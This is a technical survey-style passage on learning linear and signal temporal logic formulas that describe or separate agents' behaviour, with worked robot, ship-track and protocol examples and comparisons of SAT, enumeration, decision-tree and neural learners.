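With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A formula that 5% of random runs satisfy carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A formula that half of them satisfy carries 1 bit, and "true", which every run satisfies, carries none. Xu and Topcu also give a score of zero to formulas that no baseline run can satisfy.

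Both papers divide the gain by the length of the run. If a random robot has an independent 10% chance of being on wet floor at each step, then G(not w) holds with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 on a three-step run and 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005 on a fifty-step run. The gains are 0.46 and 7.6 bits, but both equal 0.15 bits per step.

Few formulas hold on every run of an agent. If φ holds on a share q of them, the formula of Xu and colleagues becomes

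gain = q log(q/P) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − P)).

This is zero when q equals P and reduces to −log P when q is 1. For q = 95% and P = 5% it is 3.8 bits. Swapping the two percentages also gives 3.8 bits, so a formula that the agent nearly always breaks can score as high as one it nearly always keeps. The search therefore accepts only formulas that hold on at least a chosen share of the agent's runs. It also limits the size of the formulas.

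In one test, Xu and colleagues planted patterns in 100 random walks over the numbers 1 to 10. Sixty of the walks had a 1 or 2 within the first five steps and a 9 or 10 at both steps 51 and 52. Sixty, including some of the first group, had a 1 or 2 somewhere in steps 71 to 80. The mined formula described exactly these two patterns, joined by "or". A miner that ranked rules by how often they hold would have ranked other rules higher, such as one about frequent visits to low numbers, which held on 99% of the walks but would also hold on 78% of ordinary walks. The rule "9 or 10 at steps 51 and 52" held on only 63% of the walks, against 14% of ordinary walks, but its gain was three times as large.

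P can be hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues compute it exactly for simple baselines by converting the formula into a finite-state machine and working backwards from the last step. For a complicated simulator, P has to be estimated by running the baseline and counting the runs that satisfy the formula. If none of 1,000 random runs does, P is probably below 0.3%, so the gain is at least about 8.4 bits, but there is no way to rank two such formulas from this sample.

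Information gain leaves vacuous rules in place and can even favour them. A random robot crosses wet floor often and delivers rarely, so it usually violates G(w implies F d). The trained robot satisfies the formula only because it never touches wet floor, yet the formula scores highly because its baseline probability is low. Xu and colleagues met this problem when mining the policy of a simulated robber who tries to mislead a policeman about which bank is the target. For the runs in which the policeman suspected bank 2, two conditional rules held equally often. The rule with the slightly higher gain had a condition that was true in only 1% of recorded states, while the other rule's condition was true in 98%. When they added this share, which they call the truth factor, to the ranking score, the second rule ranked well above the first.

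### Counting violations instead of runs

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) measure how badly a run violates a formula, not just whether it does. The violation cost is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Ignoring that discount, v1 = {p}, {w}, {d} has a violation cost of 1 for G(not w), because deleting the middle step is enough, and a run in which the robot spends fifty steps on wet floor has a violation cost of 50.

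One method looks for short formulas whose cost is much lower for the observed agent than for one that acts at random. It needs a complete model of the environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions and the probability of each next state after each action. A genetic algorithm generates candidates by recombining and altering formulas, and keeps those that do well on cost, size or both.

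The method can base costs on what actually happened, by scoring the recorded states, or on what the agent expected to happen. To compute the expected cost, it builds a policy that chooses the same actions the agent chose in each situation, then takes that policy's average cost in the model.

Kasenberg and Scheutz compared scoring states with scoring actions in a tiny environment that has one good state and one bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and "notry" never does. The demonstrator always tries, and in three runs of ten steps it reached the good state once. All 20 searches found G good when actions were scored, but only two did when states were scored. Most of the 20 searches that scored states returned only "always false", a formula no run can satisfy.

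G good is a guess at what the agent was aiming for. It plainly doesn't describe those runs, in which nearly every state was bad. The second experiment has the same problem, though it is less obvious. A cleaning robot with a weak battery vacuums, recharges and vacuums again, and both scoring methods returned "the room is always clean" in all 20 searches. In the recorded runs the room was never clean. It started with five units of dirt and still had one at the end. The formula scored well because a robot acting at random would have done worse. Anyone who uses violation cost to describe an agent should therefore also report how often the formula is literally true.

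The method was also slow. In the cleaning world, which has 77 states, a search that scored actions took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method is intractable for much larger environments.

### What a baseline hides

Changing the baseline can reverse the description. Xu and colleagues simulated a process that tends to drift towards small numbers. Every condition in the mined formula had the form "x is at most a" when the baseline had no drift, but "x is at least a" when the baseline drifted downward even more strongly than the process. Readers therefore can't interpret either formula without knowing its baseline.

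A baseline can also be too crude. For the robber, Xu and colleagues used one in which every position is equally likely at every step, regardless of the position before, so the baseline robber jumps around the map. One mined rule was that the real robber eventually enters a certain region and stays there for at least 30 steps. This is surprising relative to the baseline partly because the real robber moves through neighbouring cells, as any robber in that game would. An agent that takes random actions in the same environment is a better baseline because it is subject to the same physics.

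But compared with a baseline of random actions, an agent's competence looks like the most remarkable thing about it. For example, the robot whose training rewarded speed might deliver a parcel and cross the wet floor in every run. The table shows the information gain of each fact against three baselines, using invented but plausible frequencies.

| Baseline | Runs with F(p and F d) | Gain | Runs with F w | Gain |
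|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1% | 6.6 bits | 80% | 0.3 bits |
| Another robot trained for speed | 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| A robot trained to be careful | 100% | 0 bits | 2% | 5.6 bits |

Compared with random actions, the miner reports that the robot delivers parcels, which its owner already knew. It ranks the wet floor far lower, because a robot that wanders at random also gets its wheels wet. If the baseline is another robot trained for speed, the shortcut doesn't appear in the results, because both robots learned it. The same happens with an earlier version of the policy if the habit had already formed. Only comparison with the careful robot puts the shortcut at the top of the list, but that requires already having a careful robot, whose runs could also be used directly as negative traces.

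## How does a learner find the formula that separates two agents?

When a second agent's runs are available, they can replace the baseline as the negative traces. The learner then looks for a formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. Neider and Gavran call such a formula consistent with the sample, and they define the standard task as finding a consistent formula of the smallest possible size.

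### Why the formula has to be small

Without the size requirement, a learner can always succeed by listing the first difference between each positive and each negative trace, the overfitting described earlier. Take the delivery robot's two runs and two runs of the comparison robot:

- u1 = {p}, {}, {d}
- u2 = {}, {p}, {d}
- v1 = {p}, {w}, {d}
- v2 = {p}, {}, {w}, {d}

The list is "(X(not w) and X X d) or (not p)". The part in the first brackets covers u1, which differs from v1 at the second step and from v2 at the third. The last part covers u2, which differs from v1 and v2 at the first step because it does not begin with a pickup. The formula fits all four traces, but it is also true of {}, {w}, {w}, so a robot that starts without a parcel and then stays on the wet floor would be mistaken for the delivery robot. With 100 traces on each side, such a list can contain 10,000 differences.

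Now look for the smallest formula, with only v1 as a negative trace. Since u1 and v1 are identical except that v1 has w at its second step, every formula that separates them must mention w. No formula of size one or two works. Six formulas of size three do, if one counts distinct subformulas and treats "implies" as a single operator, as Neider and Gavran do:

- G(not w) and its equivalent not(F w): the robot is never on wet floor;
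- X(not w) and not(X w): the robot is not on wet floor at the second step;
- (F w) implies w: if the robot is ever on wet floor, it starts on wet floor;
- (X w) implies w: if the robot is on wet floor at the second step, it starts on wet floor.

The formulas about the second step fit only because the comparison robot happened to reach wet floor at that step. Adding v2, where the wet floor comes one step later, removes X(not w), not(X w) and "(X w) implies w", since all three are true of v2. But "(F w) implies w" still fits, as does G(not w), and only a comparison run that begins on wet floor, such as {w}, {d}, removes "(F w) implies w".

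The result also depends on how size is measured. Many later tools count every occurrence of a symbol instead of every distinct subformula. By that count, "(F w) implies w" has size four because w occurs twice, so the learner returns the smaller formula, G(not w), without needing more data.

Neider and Gavran express no preference among formulas of the same size, and their program returns the first one it finds. It can also produce other formulas consistent with the traces on request. Anyone using a miner to describe an agent should request these, because a list of equally small formulas is the quickest way to see how little the traces determine.

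### The answer depends on the comparison set

None of the six formulas includes delivery, although delivering parcels is the delivery robot's whole job. Both robots deliver, so delivery can't distinguish them.

A different comparison robot would lead to a different description. Suppose it picks up parcels and never delivers them, with the single trace v3 = {p}, {}, {}. The smallest consistent formula is now F d, "it eventually delivers", and the wet floor has disappeared from the answer. If the learner gets v1, v2 and v3 together, no formula of size three is enough. One of the smallest answers has size four:

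(not w) U d

This formula means that the robot delivers at some point and stays off wet floor until then. A robot that delivers its parcel and then drives home through a puddle also satisfies it. The longer formula "F d and G(not w)", of size six, excludes that robot. Both formulas fit the sample because the two recorded runs end with the delivery, so the learner chooses the shorter one only because it prefers small formulas, even though the two differ in meaning.

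Neider and Gavran found a formula of this shape when they tried their method on a real protocol. In Apache Zookeeper, a system for coordinating servers, the servers elect a leader by exchanging messages, and under some message timings two servers commit to different leaders. The researchers used 20 runs with this inconsistent outcome as positive traces and 20 with a consistent outcome as negative traces. The learner returned "(not r) U c", where r means that server 1 receives a message from server 2 and c means that server 1 commits to a leader. Server 1 had committed before it received a message from server 2, which caused the disagreement.

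The experimenters had to help the learner by leaving out propositions about which leader each server committed to. Otherwise, it could have returned what they already knew, that the servers disagreed. The same thing will happen with trained agents. If one agent succeeds at a task and another fails, and there is a proposition for success, the smallest formula is probably "it succeeds". To learn how their methods differ, one has to drop that proposition or compare only successful runs.

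### Handing the search to a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran find the smallest formula by translating the search into a puzzle about yes-or-no variables. Programs known as SAT solvers look for values of such variables that make a given logical statement true, and good ones can cope with statements containing millions of variables. The translation works as follows:

1. Fix a size n, starting with 1, and number the subformulas of the unknown formula from 1 to n. Number n is the whole formula.
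2. Introduce variables for its structure. Some record which symbol each subformula has at its top (a proposition or an operator), and others record which smaller subformulas it is built from. Constraints ensure that each subformula has exactly one symbol, that its parts have lower numbers and that subformula 1 is a proposition.
3. Introduce variables for its meaning. For every subformula, every trace and every step, one variable records whether the subformula is true there. Constraints copy the definitions of the operators. For example, if subformula 3 is "not" applied to subformula 2, the two must have opposite values at every step.
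4. Require the whole formula to be true at step 0 of each positive trace and false at step 0 of each negative trace.
5. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, read the formula off the structure variables. If there is none, increase n by one and start again.

With three propositions and Neider and Gavran's eight operators, the puzzle for u1, u2 and v1 has 66 variables at n = 3. In one solution, subformula 1 is w, subformula 2 applies "not" to subformula 1, and subformula 3 applies G to subformula 2. The variables for meaning then have the same yes and no values as the truth table for G(not w).

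The first formula found this way is as small as possible, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The search always ends, because the list of differences is itself a consistent formula and its size sets an upper limit. Users can add constraints, such as requiring the formula to fit a familiar template.

Guaranteeing the smallest formula takes a lot of computation. Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 artificial samples whose traces were described by only ten steps each, and it often timed out on samples with more than roughly 2,000 traces. They then ran the solver on small subsets of the traces and combined the resulting formulas with a decision tree. With their preferred settings, no run timed out, and the combined formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones.

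### Building formulas from the bottom up

A SAT solver is a general-purpose tool that isn't designed specifically for temporal logic. Instead of using one, a learner can generate formulas in order of size and check each one. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an efficient version of this approach that Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger developed for graphics processors in 2024. This version starts with the propositions, applies every operator to them, then applies every operator to the results, and so on.

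For each formula, the program stores a table of its truth values at every step of every trace. It computes the table of a larger formula directly from the tables of its parts instead of evaluating the formula from scratch. The values are stored as strings of zeros and ones, so applying X shifts each string one place to the left.

The tables also let the program discard duplicates. On the robots' traces, F d is true at every step because every run ends with a delivery. G F d, "the last step is a delivery", is true at every step for the same reason. The two tables are identical, so replacing G F d with F d in any larger formula doesn't change its truth values on these traces. The program can keep F d and drop G F d without missing a smallest solution.

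This kind of program can miss an alternative explanation because it returns only one formula from each group that agrees on the recorded traces, even when a user asks for all the smallest answers. For example, F d and G F d agree on these traces but have different implications for future runs.

Even with pruning, the number of formulas soon becomes unmanageable. With two propositions and the operators F, G, X, "and" and "or", there are about 119,000 formulas of size eight and about 40 billion of size 15. Bathie and colleagues found that complete enumeration was not feasible much beyond size eight.

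### Combining small formulas into larger ones

One way past this barrier is to enumerate only formulas of a useful kind and then join them with "and" and "or". *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) does this with a tool called Scarlet. Scarlet generates "directed formulas", which list facts in a fixed order. For example, F(p and F X d) means "the agent picks up a parcel and delivers it at some later step". The tool reads the possible orders off the traces, so it doesn't try sequences that never occur.

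Directed formulas describe things that happen, so to find rules about things that never happen, Scarlet swaps the two groups of traces and negates the formula it finds. For example, F w is true of the comparison robot's runs v1 and v2 and false of the delivery robot's, so its negation, G(not w), is true of the delivery robot's runs.

Raha and colleagues call the problem of joining the formulas Boolean set cover. Each formula correctly classifies some of the traces, and the task is to find a small combination that classifies all of them. With v1, v2 and v3 as negative traces, F d misclassifies only v1 and v2, and G(not w) misclassifies only v3. Joined by "and", they classify all five traces correctly. Scarlet searches for such combinations greedily, scoring each formula by the number of traces it classifies correctly divided by (1 + √size), where size is the size of the formula. It then tries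 joining the five highest-scoring formulas to the others.

Scarlet prints a consistent formula as soon as it finds one, then keeps looking for smaller ones, so a user who stops it early usually still gets an answer. Raha and colleagues compared it with Neider and Gavran's solver-based tool on 256 samples of up to 2,000 traces, with a 15-minute limit per sample. Scarlet hit the limit on 13 samples and the older tool on 85. On the samples that every tool in the comparison finished, Scarlet's formulas were only slightly larger.

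Scarlet gains this speed by leaving out some important formulas. It has no "until", so it can't produce (not w) U d. It also can't put F inside G, which rules out G(p implies F d), "a delivery follows every pickup". This pattern is one of the most common in hand-written specifications, and it describes something people would naturally want to know about an agent.

Bathie and colleagues' tool Bolt avoids this restriction for small formulas. It enumerates formulas with all the operators up to size eight, then combines them with "and" and "or". At that stage it only needs to know whether each formula is true at step 0 of each trace, so it can discard the rest of each table. Many formulas that differed only at later steps now have identical values, and on average Bolt can discard about 70% of them. It also discards a formula if another of the same or smaller size correctly classifies all the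 same traces.

The rest of the search keeps only the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If the search gets stuck, Bolt splits the larger group of traces in half, solves each half separately and joins the solutions. This produces a consistent formula whenever one exists among the possible combinations, but it may not be the smallest.

Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 test problems with traces of 16 to 64 steps and gave each tool one minute per problem. Bolt solved 14,374 and Scarlet 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the problems, and its formula was at least as small in 98% of cases. The program for graphics processors could handle only the 11,038 problems with shorter traces. It solved 10,948 of these, and Bolt solved 10,259.

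These results may not carry over to trained agents. In nearly all the test families, the researchers started from a formula and generated traces that obey or break it, so a reasonably compact answer was bound to exist. For two neural networks, there may be no such formula. The exception is a family that sets one positive trace against many slightly altered copies of it, with no underlying rule. Bolt solved 304 of the 500 problems in that family, and Scarlet solved 3.

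### How hard is the problem in theory?

A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and a fast method for finding them would give fast methods for thousands of other famous problems. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. This open question is whether P equals NP.

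Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, gave the first results of this kind for LTL. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, then classified every language that one can make from the operators F, G, X, "and" and "or". Finding a smallest formula is NP-complete if the language contains any of these pairs:

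- X and "and";
- X and "or";
- F and "and";
- G and "or".

Almost any useful language contains at least one of these combinations. "It picks up a parcel and later delivers it" needs F with "and", and a rule that begins "whenever" needs G with "or", since "a implies b" is short for "(not a) or b". *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that the problem is also NP-complete for full LTL if the formula may contain any number of operators that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until".

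One of Mascle and colleagues' proofs shows why finding the shortest separating formula is hard. Suppose every run of one agent contains at least one unusual event from a long list, and the other agent's run contains none. A formula such as F(a or b or c) separates them if it names at least one event from each of the first agent's runs. To keep the formula as short as possible, the learner has to find the smallest set of events that meets this condition. This is the hitting set problem, which has been known to be NP-complete since 1972. The difficulty only arises when the number of event types can grow, because learning formulas that use only F and "or" is easy when that number is fixed.

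Accepting a formula that is nearly the smallest doesn't always make the search easier. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for formulas built from F and "and", such as "a, then b, then c", can guarantee a formula within a factor of about ln n of the smallest size, where n is the number of negative traces. For 1,000 negative traces, that factor is about 7.

Fijalkow and Lagarde had claimed a similar limit for formulas built from X and "and", which state facts about particular steps. Mascle and colleagues withdrew that claim and showed that a factor of three is achievable. Such a formula needs an X for each step before the last one it mentions, so including every available fact along the way at most triples its length.

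These results all concern the worst case, and they matter less for describing agents because people want short formulas. The enumeration method's running time is exponential in the size of the formula but only proportional to the number and length of the traces, so additional runs add fairly little time.

Unless P equals NP, NP-completeness rules out exact learners that run in polynomial time. Mascle and colleagues write that such learners would then need exponential time, but this does not follow, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

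### When a few traces don't fit

All the learners so far insist on a perfect fit, which makes them fragile. Suppose the delivery robot also produced the run

- u3 = {w}, {p}, {d}

because someone had mopped the floor where it was parked. G(not w) is now false of one of the delivery robot's own runs. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, measure such failures with a loss, the share of all traces that the formula puts in the wrong group. G(not w) is wrong about one trace in five (u3, but not u1, u2, v1 or v2), so its loss is 0.2.

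Their learner accepts any loss up to a threshold the user chooses. It uses MaxSAT, a variant of SAT with hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and soft constraints, each with a weight. The constraints on the formula's structure and the meaning of its operators remain hard. The requirements that the formula be true of each positive trace and false of each negative one become soft. The solver maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies, and the learner increases the formula size n until the loss is within the threshold.

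The table gives the results for several formulas on the five traces.

| Formula | Meaning | Size | Wrong about | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not p | it does not begin with a pickup | 2 | u1 | 0.2 |
| X p | it picks up a parcel at the second step | 2 | u1 | 0.2 |
| G(not w) | it is never on wet floor | 3 | u3 | 0.2 |
| (F w) implies w | if it is ever on wet floor, it starts there | 3 | none | 0 |
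| X G(not w) | it is never on wet floor after the first step | 4 | none | 0 |
| G(w implies F p) | after any wet floor, it still has a pickup to come | 5 | none | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the learner stops at size two and returns "not p" or X p. With a lower threshold, it returns "(F w) implies w". It never returns G(not w), which most people would consider the best short summary. Tolerating errors is meant to keep one odd run from ruling out that formula, but it also lets the learner accept smaller formulas that misclassify a different run.

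This happens partly because there are only five traces. Over hundreds of runs, a coincidence such as X p would fail much more often than a real habit with rare exceptions. But no amount of data shows whether u3 is an error that the learner should ignore or a sign of real behavior. The last formula in the table suggests u3 is real behavior, with the robot willing to cross wet floor on its way to a parcel but not after its last pickup. Someone deciding between these readings needs to see the traces that the formula misclassifies as well as the loss.

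A low loss can also be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. In a sample with 950 positive and 50 negative traces, the formula "true" has a loss of only 0.05. Gaglione and colleagues let each trace have its own weight, and giving each group half of the total weight would raise the loss of "true" to 0.5.

Scarlet can also tolerate errors, and Raha and colleagues found that it was faster than the MaxSAT learner at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%. Neural networks can learn formulas from large noisy samples, but they generally don't guarantee that the formula fits.

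### Preferring plausible formulas

The MaxSAT learner selects formulas only by errors and size, so it cannot rank G(not w) above X p for being a more sensible description of a robot. Bayesian methods can encode such a preference. Kim, Muise and colleagues applied one to plans in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (2019). A contrastive explanation states what is true of one group of runs and not of another, so finding one is the same separation task. According to Neider and Roy, the method searches among a set of interpretable templates from software development and is designed to find formulas that are robust to noise.

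The general principle is to give every candidate formula a prior probability, which represents how plausible it is before anyone has seen the traces. The learner multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of the observed grouping if the formula is the true rule. In the simplest model of noise, each trace independently ends up in the wrong group with probability e. A formula that is wrong about m of N traces then has the likelihood

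eᵐ (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ᵐ.

Suppose each candidate formula must fit either the absence template, G(not a), or the response template, G(a implies F b). X p and "(F w) implies w" fit neither, so their prior is zero. With three propositions, there are three absence formulas and six response formulas. If the two templates are equally plausible and each divides its probability equally among its formulas, G(not w) has twice the prior of G(w implies F p).

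For e = 0.1, the likelihood of G(not w) on the five traces is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.07, because it misclassifies u3. G(w implies F p) classifies all five correctly, so its likelihood is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, nine times as high. After multiplying by the priors, the response rule is still 4.5 times as probable as G(not w). The order reverses only if e is above one third, which would mean expecting more than a third of the runs to be in the wrong group.

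## How do decision trees learn formulas from numerical signals?

The learners in the previous section choose among predefined propositions. If the data are numbers, such as a robot's distance from the nearest wall, someone must decide in advance what counts as "near". Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas include numerical thresholds and time limits, which a learner can choose itself.

STL's basic statements, called predicates, compare a signal with a number, as in x > 2. Its temporal operators have time bounds, counted from the current step. G[0,10](x > 2) means that x stays above 2 from now through the next ten steps. F[5,10](x > 2) means that x exceeds 2 at some point between five and ten steps from now. STL also has a bounded "until", but the learners in this section use only F and G, combined with "and", "or" and "not".

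### Measuring the margin

An STL formula is true or false on a run, and it also has a robustness, a number that gives the margin. Positive robustness means that the run satisfies the formula, and negative robustness means that it violates it. The rules are:

- for x > c, take the value of x minus c, and for x < c, take c minus the value of x;
- for "not φ", reverse the sign of φ's robustness;
- for "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two, and for "φ or ψ", the larger;
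- for G[a,b] φ, take the minimum of φ's robustness over the interval;
- for F[a,b] φ, take the maximum over the interval.

Suppose a robot's distances from the wall at steps 0 to 3 are 5, 3.2, 2.5 and 4 metres. For G[0,3](x > 2), the margins are 3, 1.2, 0.5 and 2, so the robustness is 0.5. For F[0,1](x < 3), the margins are −2 and −0.2, so the robustness is −0.2, and the robot missed the 3-metre threshold by 20 centimetres. Joining the two formulas with "and" also gives a robustness of −0.2.

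A robustness of 0.5 means that any run whose distances differ from the original run's by less than half a metre at every step also satisfies the formula. The number is harder to interpret when a formula mixes quantities. If one part concerns distance and another speed, "and" takes the minimum of a value in metres and a value in metres per second, and measuring the distance in centimetres instead can change which is smaller.

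### Growing a tree

A decision tree sorts examples by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016), in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, use short STL formulas as the questions. Their learner starts with all the positive and negative runs and proceeds as follows:

1. For each signal, consider four kinds of test: F or G over some interval, with the signal above or below some threshold. Search for the interval and threshold that best separate the two groups.
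2. Send the runs that satisfy the best test down one branch and the rest down the other.
3. Repeat on each branch with the runs that reached it.
4. Stop when nearly all the runs on a branch belong to one group, or when the tree reaches a depth limit. Label the branch with the larger group.

The procedure is greedy, because it picks the best test at each point and never reconsiders. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete.

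To compare tests, the learner needs a measure of how mixed a group of runs is. One such measure is entropy. If a share p of the runs comes from one agent, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 if all the runs come from the same agent. The gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two branches, weighted by their numbers of runs. This is also called information gain, but it measures how well a test sorts labelled runs, whereas the information gain of Xu and colleagues measured how surprising a formula is under a baseline.

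Suppose there are four runs each from agents A and B, and their smallest distances from the wall are:

- agent A: 3, 2.5, 4 and 1.5 metres;
- agent B: 1, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2 metres.

The entropy before any split is 1 bit. The table compares two tests, each applied to the whole run.

| Test | Runs that satisfy it | Runs that violate it | Entropy of the branches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(x > 2) | 3 of A, 1 of B | 1 of A, 3 of B | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.19 bits |
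| G(x > 2.3) | 3 of A | 1 of A, 4 of B | 0 and 0.72 | 0.55 bits |

The second test is better because one of its branches is pure. The other branch holds five of the eight runs and has an entropy of 0.72, so the average entropy is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45. For G(x > 2.3), agent A's run with a minimum of 3 metres has robustness 0.7, and its run with a minimum of 1.5 metres has robustness −0.8, which makes the second run a clear exception to the formula.

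Every threshold from 2.2 up to just below 2.5 gives the same gain of 0.55, so an optimisation program that makes small changes to the threshold within this range finds no improvement. Bombara and colleagues therefore weight each run by the size of its robustness when they calculate the gain. In the example, the weighted gain falls steadily from 0.61 at 2.2 to 0.47 at 2.5, so the program can tell which direction to move the threshold. They also argue that the weighting tends to place thresholds as far as possible from both groups, but they left the comparison with unweighted measures to future work. The weighting doesn't have that effect here, because the weighted gain is highest at 2.2, which is the minimum of one of agent B's runs.

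### Reading the formula off the tree

Each path from the root to a leaf labelled A becomes a series of tests joined by "and", with "not" in front of those the runs fail. Joining the paths with "or" gives the whole formula. If the tree stops after one test, the formula is G(x > 2.3), which misclassifies one run. Two more tests can isolate that run, and the formula becomes

G(x > 2.3) or (not G(x > 2.3) and not G(x > 1.6) and G(x > 1.2)).

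In other words, Agent A either stays more than 2.3 metres from the wall or has a closest approach of between 1.2 and 1.6 metres. This fits all eight runs, but the second condition describes only one of them, so the shorter formula describes the agent better.

Bombara and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated ship tracks, half of them normal. The normal ships sail through a passage between an island and a peninsula to a harbour. The others visit the island first, or turn back to sea in the passage. With the simple tests described above, the trees misclassified 0.4% of the tracks held back from training. One of the formulas combined six tests in this pattern:

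(φ1 and φ2) or (not φ1 and ((φ3 and φ4 and φ5) or (not φ3 and φ6)))

Here φ3 means "y exceeds 30.6 at some time between 109 and 277", and the other five tests are similar. Few readers could keep the whole formula in mind, and a full tree with four levels can have 15 tests. Bombara and colleagues' English summary of another formula is simpler than the formula. They write that normal ships never go below y = 24.2, but the formula contains an "or" that allows some ships that do to count as normal.

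The deeper branches sometimes capture real patterns rather than noise. One of them led the researchers to notice that some normal ships never reach the harbour, because their tracks stop just after the passage. This would have been hard to spot in plots of the tracks.

Two later variants change the tests or how the trees are built:

- In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020), the tests compare a formula's robustness with a learned number instead of with zero. The tree still converts to STL, since a robustness above 0.5 for x > 2 simply means x > 2.5.
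- Bombara and Belta (2021), in *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, extend the method to runs that arrive over time.

### Choosing all the tests together

A greedy learner can reject a test that looks mediocre alone but would work well with a later one. Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, avoid this by choosing all the tests at once. They fix a maximum depth and write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program treats each run as a unit of flow through the tree that reaches the exit only if it arrives at a leaf with the right label. A solver maximises the number of runs that reach the exit.

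On the ship tracks, this gave a formula with only two tests. The ship must keep y above 23.168 from step 13 to step 59 and x below 25.483 from step 50 to step 59. The method also classified more tracks correctly than the one in *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees* (Aasi, Vasile and colleagues, 2021), which combines several small trees.

The best tree for a sample can be a poor description. Liang and colleagues' method correctly sorted all 200 signals of four kinds from a simulated industrial process, but it used seven tests, one of which checks the signal only at step 210. Their program can trade accuracy for fewer tests, but they turned that setting off in their experiments.

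### Learning formulas by gradient descent

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments that reduce the error. In *TLINet*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a network whose parts correspond to the parts of an STL formula. One layer holds predicates with adjustable thresholds. Another holds temporal operators, with adjustable start and end times and a switch between F and G. A third determines which subformulas to include and whether to join them with "and" or "or". The output is the robustness of the whole formula, and training raises it for positive runs and lowers it for negative ones. A penalty on included subformulas keeps the formula short. After training, the network's settings specify the formula.

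Minimum and maximum make training difficult because each depends on a single value, so training gets no information about the others. A common remedy is softmax, a weighted average that gives larger values more weight. But softmax can change the sign of the robustness. Li, Cai and colleagues give an example in which the margins for "eventually s > 1" are 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2. The maximum is 0.1, so the run satisfies the formula, but softmax gives −0.246, which counts as a violation. Their replacement rescales the margins first so that the largest dominates. It gives 0.076 in the example, and they prove that the sign is always right with suitable settings.

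### Precise numbers without a precise meaning

Li, Cai and colleagues trained three versions of the network on the ship tracks. All three classified every track correctly, yet they produced different formulas:

| Network | Condition on x | Condition on y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 25.89 at some step from 55 to 60 | above 23.77 at every step from 0 to 16 |
| 2 | below 31.00 at some step from 58 to 60 | above 24.60 at every step from 10 to 16 |
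| 3 | below 37.05 at some step from 49 to 55 | above 23.71 at every step from 11 to 14 |

They read the first column of conditions as "the vessel eventually reaches the port", but the thresholds range from 25.89 to 37.05, although the port is in one place. As in the wall example, any threshold in the gap between the two groups separates them equally well. The exact decimals depend on where the search stopped, but a reader could easily take them for a property of the ships.

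The time windows have the same problem. The researchers took the condition on y to mean that the ship never reaches the island, but all three windows end by step 16 of 60. A ship that turned towards the island at step 30 and then went to the harbour could satisfy all three formulas. One test in Bombara and colleagues' experiments with a simulated engine had an even narrower window, from 59.4 to 59.7 seconds. That is about one sample, since the simulation recorded 200 in 60 seconds.

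Some variation in the learned formulas is harmless. Li, Cai and colleagues also trained the network five times to recognise waves with a period of 20 steps among waves with a period of 40. Some of the formulas required the signal to keep dropping below about zero and others required it to keep rising above about zero, but both are true of any such wave. The start of the inner time window varied too, but its length, which distinguishes the waves, was always 11 or 12 steps, just over half the shorter period. Repeating the training and comparing the results is therefore an easy way to find out which numbers matter.

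Narrow time windows also appear when researchers adapt a formula to new conditions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* that formulas learned in one setting became less accurate in another, so they refitted the formulas with some data from the new setting. Their refitted ship formula requires x to be at most 38.6 at step 25 or 26, and y to be at least 24.1 at steps 11 and 12, so it can't be read as a statement about reaching the harbour.

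A formula can also omit much of what an agent does. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned a formula from runs of a simulated robot arm that had to put block A and then block B in a basket. The formula requires block A to stay inside a rectangle from step 24 to step 38, and doesn't mention block B. It misclassified only about 2% of the test runs, because block A's position was nearly enough to tell success from failure. For a new run from the same source, the method gives a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability. But this kind of guarantee concerns the labels, and would hold equally for a formula with arbitrary thresholds.

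### Describing robot policies with weighted formulas

*Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) applies these ideas directly to trained policies. Its method, TLNet, does not learn thresholds or time windows. People define the predicates in advance, mostly as distances below a threshold, and F and G always cover the whole run. Every formula has the form "F(task) and G(constraint)". The network learns which predicates to put in each part, and a weight for each predicate that is meant to show its importance.

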